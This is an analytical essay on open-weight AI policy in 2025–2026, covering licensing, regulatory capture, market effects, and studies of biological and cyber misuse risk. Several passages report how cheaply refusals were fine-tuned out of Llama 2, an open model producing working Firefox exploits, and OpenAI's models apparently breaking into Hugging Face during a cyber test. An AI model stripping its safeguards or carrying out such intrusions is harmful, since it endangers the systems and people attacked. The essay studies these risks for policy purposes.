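Anthropic has more to gain from limits than any of the academics, since it sells closed models and has never released an open-weight one. It had to explain its position in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, which it suspected of distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model).

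The industry answered with a letter that NVIDIA published on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei rejected a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thought it made no difference whether such a government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He wanted to stop the sale of advanced chips to China and crack down on large-scale distillation.

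He still considered the irreversibility of release a concern, but a secondary one. He agreed that it may make open models riskier, but argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed mandatory pre-release tests to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs that it might not follow its developers' intentions. He admitted that the tests would have to be global, and thought China might agree to them because a biological attack would threaten it too.

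Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He expected biology to favour attackers, since someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and said that no one should decide this in advance. Bengio and Tegmark had gone further in 2023, when both wanted to require developers to prove that a system was safe before proceeding.

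Critics doubted that testing would differ much from banning in practice. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic sells to the American government and military, and said that worrying about capable AI in the wrong state's hands is not a safety argument. This is a fair objection to the parts about chips and distillation, but it does not apply to the proposal for tests. The firm also pointed to that month's break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out during an internal cyber test. The break-in involved no open weights, which supports Amodei's view that closed models need testing too.

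Masnick's complaint depends on whether examiners would judge a model as its developer supplied it or, as Mowshowitz had wanted in 2023, together with any cheap modification of it. The second test would be stricter for open developers than for closed ones that can keep their safeguards in place. Amodei did not say which test he preferred. He described research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Such training might let more of them pass the stricter test.

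## Would licensing have protected the leading companies?

LeCun, Mozilla and the investors disagreed about much, but they all warned that the wrong rules would protect the leading companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, traces this idea to George Stigler, who in 1971 described established firms supporting strict rules, such as licences, because the rules kept newcomers out. The study defines regulatory capture more broadly, as any policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so a company that lobbies successfully for weak rules can also capture policy.

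The accusation of 2023 combined four claims:

- Licensing raises the fixed costs of making a model.
- Large firms bear those costs more easily than small ones.
- The large firms wanted licensing for that reason.
- Open models would otherwise weaken their hold on the market.

Whether a company lobbied for a rule doesn't show whether the rule would benefit it, because a rule can help a company that never asked for it or fail to provide the advantage a company sought.

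### What a licence costs, and whom it hurts

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation, the kind that governs new drugs, as a required minimum of experiments plus a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Running the experiments, writing the reports and waiting for a decision all cost money. The costs that matter for competition are those that are no lower for smaller developers. An outside audit, for example, costs about the same whether a model has ten thousand users or ten million.

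Suppose a licence costs every developer $2 million a year in staff, tests and audits, and a second version of the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million.

| Hypothetical developer | Annual budget | Share of budget, no exemption | Share of budget, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| Large | $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the small developer would lose a fifth of its budget, while the effect on the large one would be negligible. The exemption would reduce the small developer's payment to nothing. A company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 0.4% of that revenue, which is unlikely to determine whether it survives. If money were the only burden, a sensible threshold would remove most of the unfairness.

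The threshold in the example comes from a draft bill that two members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026. The bill would put binding duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained very capable models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these companies would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and that some other duties would also apply to smaller frontier developers. The large developer's budget in the example is also realistic, if somewhat low. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

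The delay from licensing is harder to deal with than the expense. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on AI benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so a six-month wait for a licence would erase between 30% and 50% of a developer's lead. An established company can keep selling its last approved model while examiners review the next one, but a newcomer has nothing to sell until its first model is approved.

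A bill that Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #179 Part 2* would apply its full licensing scheme only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. According to the first analysis he saw, the bill would not kill open source, but the regulator could change the thresholds. A start-up deciding whether to spend five years on a model has to take that possibility into account.

Budget matters much less for open models, because even a rich developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A licence that required recall or monitoring would therefore have disadvantaged open developers regardless of their wealth, including Meta, one of the largest companies in the world. The advocates could have complained more accurately that such a licence would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from Meta and from any smaller developer that wanted to publish a model above the threshold.

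Government permission does not always help the leading companies. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under pressure from the Trump administration, which cited security concerns. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed as "voluntary" in name only. Both companies faced delays and uncertainty that developers of weaker models avoided.

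Europe will probably supply the best evidence on compliance costs, because its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If developers disclosed their compliance spending, anyone could check whether larger companies spend a smaller share of their revenue on it. A cluster of models just below the compute threshold would also suggest that the duties are burdensome. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani predicted a two-tier market if Biden's reporting duty proved burdensome, with some developers keeping their models small enough to avoid it.

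### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected licensing altogether in 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that governments could not enforce a licence and that trying to would concentrate the industry further.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would be hard to enforce because malicious developers would not apply for a licence. The government would have to find unlicensed training itself, for example by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the amount needed to train an image classifier of the same quality fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same trend, a model that cost $100 million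 to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and too many people could afford it for any government to monitor them all. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that licensing only the most powerful models would help for a few years at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Falcon, the open model from the United Arab Emirates that Christopher Manning had compared favourably with LLaMA. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million assumes a price near the bottom of the range, which is reasonable for a bulk order.

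Falling costs also affect the exemption that Altman had offered smaller developers in his testimony. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from the same month, set out the exemption, under which companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. In 2023 only a few very rich companies could hope to cross such a threshold. If a capability threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, smaller and smaller companies reach it, until the start-ups that were meant to be exempt need licences. A fixed compute threshold keeps small developers exempt, but the models they can build without a licence become more capable every year. A regulator can adjust either threshold, but must choose each time between more danger and more burden on small companies.

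Kapoor and Narayanan listed several harms that would follow if only a handful of companies could build the best models. A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of apps at once. A job applicant rejected by one hiring tool might find that every employer used the same tool. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say, and might influence what millions of people think. The companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand AI. The first two harms come from everyone using the same model, which could equally happen with an open one. LeCun, for example, wanted a whole industry to build on one open standard. But the owners of a closed model have more control over what it says, since nobody else can retrain it.

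Their two arguments are in some tension, because a licence that a government cannot enforce does not protect anyone from rivals. Both can be partly true if some rivals obey and others do not. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* describes a case in which American competitors pay for the licence and foreign ones carry on without it. The leading American companies would then have less to fear from start-ups at home but no protection from a laboratory in Beijing, unless the government also stopped Americans from using that laboratory's models. This advantage is narrower than the one LeCun described when he warned that a few companies would control AI.

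Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a more varied group of universities, companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models. They accepted that open models needed guardrails but did not yet say which. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) suggested that governments could learn about the risks through outside audits and reports of harmful incidents without growing much. A small developer would probably find it easier to report an incident than to wait for permission, though a report comes only after something has gone wrong.

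Other critics thought Altman had asked for too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing "especially insufficient" if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities. A lower threshold would cover more of the harms people were already suffering, but it would burden the small developers the exemption was meant to protect.

### What the companies asked for in private

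The claim about motives is the hardest to prove. A few weeks before Altman testified, someone leaked a Google memo containing the sentence "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* points out that a licence would provide one, but does not question Altman's good intentions. The memo shows that somebody at Google thought both companies were vulnerable to competitors, but not why Altman wanted licences.

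The evidence of what OpenAI told European officials is better, and it points the other way. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), Time published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that the draft AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI also asked for exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. That is close to what Andrew Ng and the three European governments wanted in 2023.

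OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it gave foundation model developers a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

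A company that wanted heavy rules to keep rivals out had reason to welcome the high-risk label, since it could afford the paperwork better than a group like EleutherAI could, but OpenAI resisted the label. This counts against the simplest version of the accusation, though a subtler version is still possible. The European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, whereas Altman's licences would have applied to more powerful models that hardly anyone could yet build. A company might selfishly want light rules for the first and strict rules for the second. OpenAI may also have changed its mind after writing the paper, which it did before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman went to the Senate.

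Wei and colleagues looked for capture more systematically, through 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. The specialists included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. They described companies that supported regulation in public but were much less keen in private, and trade associations that generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Only three talked about companies using policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, said that building barriers to entry through regulation "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", meaning that the cost of computing already kept most rivals out.

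The other doubter reasoned that AI companies were not trying to build moats because their products were not yet commercially successful. Anthropic and OpenAI had commercially successful products by late 2026, so the interviews are a better guide to 2023 than to the present. They also record opinions about motives rather than evidence of them. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies could gain from regulation without wanting it to be severe, by asking the government to write their existing practices into law. This would require little change from them and force competitors to work to the same standard.

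Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues cautioned against saying so while the debate continued. They also doubted the sincerity of some of the accusers, particularly companies whose own interests the accusation served, citing LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

The history of the technology industry gives the accusers little support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but acknowledges that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It argues that there is a greater risk from groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, which might use a regulator to protect themselves. But a regulator can come to depend on the leading companies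 without anyone planning it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who know they do not understand a technology turn to the dominant firms for expertise, and that these firms have their own interests. On that view, the agency Altman proposed in May 2023 could have ended up serving OpenAI even if he was completely sincere.

OpenAI still asks for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called on Congress in September to impose mandatory safety rules on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models and to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He wrote that the rules should not entrench incumbents or become "open-weights policy by another name". The rules would bind OpenAI, which counts in its favour. But he also hoped that the company's system for monitoring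 its models and reporting incidents would help shape federal policy, which is close to what the former staffer described. And an exemption for start-ups does OpenAI very little harm if the competitors it worries about are Google, Meta and Anthropic.

Amodei distinguished between a policy's effects and his own motives when he rejected a ban on Chinese open models in July 2026. In the statement that Anthropic published, he accepted that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". Outsiders can measure only the effects. Establishing the companies' motives in 2023 would require emails or board papers in which executives discussed what a licence would do to their rivals. The documents Time obtained record what OpenAI told officials, but not its internal discussions.

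### Whether open models weaken the large companies

In their appeals in autumn 2023, Mozilla and LeCun assumed that open models threatened concentrated power. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) had disputed this in August. Meredith Whittaker was at the Signal Foundation and Sarah Myers West was at the AI Now Institute. Neither was an ally of the large technology companies. The paper accepted that open models let more people examine AI and build on it. But it called openness necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field, because anyone who downloads a model still needs resources that a few companies control.

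Open-source developers still depended on the largest companies, most obviously for computing power. A company that builds a popular app on a free model has to pay for the computing behind every answer, and with enough users that can cost more than the original training. By one rough estimate, ChatGPT used more computing power every week than GPT-4's training had needed. Most developers trained their models with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which works only with Nvidia's chips. Even the non-profit EleutherAI relied on Amazon's computers, which it accessed through two of its corporate supporters, Stability AI and Hugging Face.

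Anyone can download large collections of text from the web, so data is less of a barrier than it seems. But the raw text is full of spam and repetition. The international group that built BLOOM, an open model, combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Large companies can more easily pay for this work.

Widder and colleagues were also suspicious of free software tools. Most AI researchers wrote their programs with PyTorch, which Meta had created and still helped fund. Three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth had worked there before. When outsiders build models with PyTorch, Meta can easily fit their work into its own products, and students learn to work the way Meta does. Google had a similar arrangement with its own tool, TensorFlow.

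Meta was an incumbent too. It had data centres, billions of users and a strong position in the tools other developers relied on, although it did not sell access to a leading model as OpenAI did. Widder and colleagues wrote that they took up the subject because many of the loudest calls for open-source exemptions came from the companies that open models were supposed to challenge. They argued that if those companies expected to gain from exemptions, the exemptions might concentrate power further.

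A licence that stopped the release of open models could still harm competition, because those models may be necessary for it even though publishing them is not enough. The paper took no position on whether openness was good or bad in general. Amba Kak, who ran the institute where West worked, signed the Mozilla statement about two months later. Open-source advocates mostly did not dispute the criticism. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed that openness alone was "not a magic bullet" and called for public investment in digital infrastructure.

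### Prices and market shares in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the makers of open models have changed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported that Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future models private. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. By July 2026, Chinese developers dominated open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Kimi K3, the strongest challenger to the American companies that month, came from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

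This weakens one part of Widder and colleagues' case, the claim that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and run large AI systems from start to finish. Moonshot, which is not one of the corporations they had in mind, came close to the American frontier. But if American officials are right about distillation by Chinese laboratories, some open models owe part of their quality to the closed companies they compete with.

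Open models appear to put pressure on prices. In June 2026, Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, said that some open models were as good as the paid ones "without the price tag", and that businesses' switch to cheaper models was an "existential" risk. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also reported a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in one month. Replit, the coding company whose chief executive signed the investors' letter in 2023, tested Kimi K3 and found it very good at design. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone would welcome.

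The market share figures support different conclusions because they measure different things. Mark Surman's figure of nearly 30% for open models covers only text processed through OpenRouter, whose customers are developers who like to compare models. Many large businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic instead. Open models are also cheap, so 30% of the text would be a much smaller share of spending. PitchBook gives Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 54% of the business market for AI coding. Its analysts thought that open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek were narrowing the gap on benchmarks but could not replace a tool that customers had already built into their systems. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argued that large technology firms lock customers into their existing products.

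Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by the company's standards and mainly blamed competition from OpenAI and complaints about Anthropic's own models. At least in that quarter, another closed company seems to have hurt Anthropic more than open models did. Lehane, who has an interest in saying so, wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier.

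The effect also depends on the company. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open models. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic could be left with thin profit margins if AI becomes a commodity. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed the industry letter that Nvidia published in July, so the prediction is far from perfect. A business that switches from Claude to Kimi K3 reduces Anthropic's revenue, but it may run the new model on computers rented from Amazon or Microsoft. Competition among model makers can therefore increase while the owners of chips and data centres become more powerful.

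Researchers could measure this better using the prices businesses pay. They could track the price of routine work, such as summarising documents, and the price of work that only the best closed models can do, before and after the release of a strong open model. If the price of routine work fell much faster, open models would probably be the reason. Researchers would also need to trace where the customers' savings went, since a start-up that pays less for its model and more for its data centre has only moved its spending from one large supplier to another.

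## Do open weights add danger or make AI safer?

Governments might still want to restrict open models that make serious crimes much easier, even if those models lower prices and weaken the leading companies. In the autumn of 2023 both sides spoke confidently about this danger, though hardly anyone had measured it. Researchers have since run experiments on the danger from biological weapons, and the American and British governments now test how far open models trail closed ones.

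### Marginal risk and a phishing email

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk, the added danger that Christopher Manning had thought small in LLaMA's case, into a method for assessing deliberate misuse. The NTIA later judged open weights by the same standard. The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and staff of GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so several had an interest in open release. Their method asks six questions about each kind of misuse:

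1. Who would misuse the model, and how?
2. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the harm, given those defences?
5. How easily could the defences adapt?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

They applied the questions to a 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. The study described the threat clearly: someone with little skill plans the campaign and has a language model write the emails. It gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of the total harm. It also gave little detail on how well the filters in email services and operating systems would work against these emails, though the filters can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

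A hypothetical case shows why answering the fourth question requires numbers. Suppose a criminal can write 50 tailored emails a day by hand or 2,000 with a model, and filters stop 98% of them. One email a day gets through without the model, and 40 get through with it. If the criminal used a closed model and its owner shut the account after 500 emails, 10 would get through that day, so an open model would let through 30 more than the closed one. But the owner might not notice the misuse, because an email asking someone to open an invoice looks like ordinary office work. In that case, the open model would add nothing.

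The defences might also improve, for example if email services used AI to spot fraud or limited how much a new account could send. The calculation also assumes that writing emails is what limits criminals, when the limit might be finding victims or moving the money. Most criminals can write a begging note themselves, but Senators Blumenthal and Hawley complained in June 2023 that LLaMA wrote one when ChatGPT refused, and they addressed almost none of these factors.

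Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that the studies might still be right, but said that none of the six showed that open models increase risk.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a much firmer conclusion in their own analysis of fake sexual images. They called the marginal risk from open models considerable and thought it would be hard to defend against. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image generators made the abuse easier because one person could fine-tune a model to depict a particular woman, then share it with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, where no company can block them. Such images were the best-documented harm from open models when Altman and LeCun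 were arguing about extinction, though neither man's argument depended on them.

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that searches for security flaws. ChatGPT and Llama 2 spotted the same flaw in a piece of code, and defenders can run such tools before attackers do. But they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance. By October 2026, the judgement looked less sound. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users.

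The method's creators acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. Another problem is that the baseline for comparison changes with every release. If ten successive open models each raise a risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

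### Experiments on biological weapons

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) addressed open weights more directly than the other main experiments on AI and biological weapons. Its 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. For one to three hours, they played terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus, and they made their intentions obvious. They used Meta's Llama 2 and a copy that other developers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

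Meta's version almost always refused. The altered copy nearly always complied, and all but one participant found it much more useful. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Altering the model cost about $200, while training the original cost several million dollars. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the means to make biological weapons, no matter how good the safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for very large harms.

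The experiment showed that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but no group worked with the internet alone, so it could not show whether the altered model was more useful than a search engine. *Propaganda or Science*, a blog post that went through the biology references in Seger and colleagues' paper on open release, objected that the evidence ultimately rested on one experiment "without a control group". The post also described the paper as arguing for a ban, which overstates what Seger and colleagues recommended. One of the researchers behind the experiment later accepted that an internet-only group would have made it more rigorous, but said its main point concerned future models. That point may be right, but it is a forecast that an experiment on Llama 2 could not test.

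A few months later, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) made the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three people each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

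Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. But with only four internet-only teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The people on a team also mattered more than its tools. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to an extra team of experienced chatbot users that scored almost twice as high as the main teams that had a model in the same scenario. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers, but noted that fewer experts had scored its plan and that it had skipped a review that lowered the other teams' scores.

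RAND's result is weaker evidence about open models than it seems. The main text identifies the two models only as "LLM A" and "LLM B". LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Its poor results therefore partly reflect safeguards that anyone could remove if the weights were published. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers.

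The largest experiment tested laboratory work instead of plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus, using harmless stand-ins. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

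The people with AI did get further, reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn manual skills better by watching.

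On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Together with the laboratory trial, this supports Andrew Ng's argument that advice is the easier part of making a weapon. The argument may not hold for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may need only the advice.

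Only Gopal and colleagues are known to have tested open weights, and they had no comparison group using only the internet. Hong and colleagues used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so their trial is a reasonable guide to how much an open model of mid-2025 ability could help a beginner. None of the experiments compared an open model with a closed one whose safeguards were working, a comparison governments need when deciding whether to restrict the release of open weights.

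### Research that needed the weights

The clearest safety benefit of open weights is that they allow research an ordinary API does not. Researchers who want to know why a model gives a particular answer have to examine its internal calculations, which a company keeps hidden if it sells only the replies. Kapoor and colleagues listed studies that had used open models to trace how a model completes a sentence, to develop hidden marks that identify AI-written text, and to show how little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment after a company has withdrawn its product.

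Much of this research used old or small models. The study of how a model completes a sentence used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that release, and researchers were still learning from the model years later. This is a good argument against restricting every open model, but it gives less support to publishing the most powerful ones. Findings about a small model may not hold for a large one, so some researchers need the weights of recent models, though the vetted access that Seger and colleagues proposed might be enough. Weights alone are not enough for some research. For instance, researchers also need the training data to find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in it.

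The history of open-source software shows that a tool useful to attackers can help defenders more, if defenders use it first. Programmers have long searched for flaws in their own code, before criminals find them, using "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. Language models have already made one popular fuzzer more thorough.

Outsiders scrutinize a model mainly by testing what it does, because nobody can read its weights the way a programmer can read a faulty line of code. The Firefox result also complicates the comparison for software itself, because a published fix tells attackers where the fault was, and a model that can exploit it in hours makes any delay in updating more dangerous. Supporting LeCun's claim that openness makes AI safer would require evidence that outsiders' discoveries led to safer models and that people who had used the unsafe ones switched.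 None of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues listed provided that evidence.

### Hugging Face's defence

Open models can also help defenders directly, as Hugging Face found after the break-in of July 2026. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking AI agents and wanted a language model to work out what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days and sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

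Hugging Face has an interest in this story because its business is hosting open models. But it gave a specific account of a real emergency, and it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving security teams versions with fewer restrictions, although a company might still not want to send its secrets to those developers.

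GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refused so little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. A criminal would benefit from this as much as Hugging Face did. The attackers in July were OpenAI's closed models, so open weights helped only the defence in this incident. But one incident is not enough to tell which side they help more often.

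### How far behind open models are

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer's controls protect the public only until an open model has the same ability. Governments, software companies and hospitals have until then to prepare. They can also study what people do with the closed model before anyone releases an open one, which cannot be reversed.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of general ability and keeps a separate index for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the body Sunak promised in 2023, tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

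| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 2026 | General | about 3 months |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. He put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

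These figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it more capable.

Even a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. Two of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI measured were in closed models from April 2026, and it warned that its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

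The lag between open and closed models affects both sides' arguments. If open models are only three months behind, a closed developer's safeguards delay misuse by only three months, and a country that restricts its own open models gains little while others keep publishing theirs. If they are ten months behind, open models add less to what the strongest closed models can already do, and defenders have longer to prepare. The danger remains in both cases, because an attack that a closed model's safeguards would have stopped may succeed months later with an open model.

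Developers can choose to lengthen the delay a little. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to fix an urgent fault in a browser, but far too little for a hospital to replace old equipment. Any safeguards Z.ai added would also not have stopped people who removed them.

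### Safeguards against biological weapons

Readers can use the lag to estimate when the public could download a model as capable as those closed developers had started to guard more heavily. All the large companies already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but in May 2025 Anthropic also applied a stricter level of protection to Claude Opus 4. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* says Anthropic did so specifically because of biological concerns.

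If open models lag by three months, Epoch AI's average, one with general ability similar to Claude Opus 4's would have appeared in about August 2025. If they lag by eight to ten months, the figure from secret tests, it would have appeared between January and March 2026. Such a model almost certainly existed by June 2026, when GLM-5.2 was released. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which is newer and stronger than Claude Opus 4. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

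So for at least six months, and perhaps more than a year, anyone has been able to download a model with roughly the same general ability as Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic tightened its protections. This suggests that one company's safeguards can delay public access but not prevent it. Open models may still have been worse than Claude Opus 4 at biology, because general ability is an average and a model that is good at coding may know less about viruses. It is also unclear whether Anthropic needed the protections. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where beginners with AI did no better at completing the core tasks than beginners without it.

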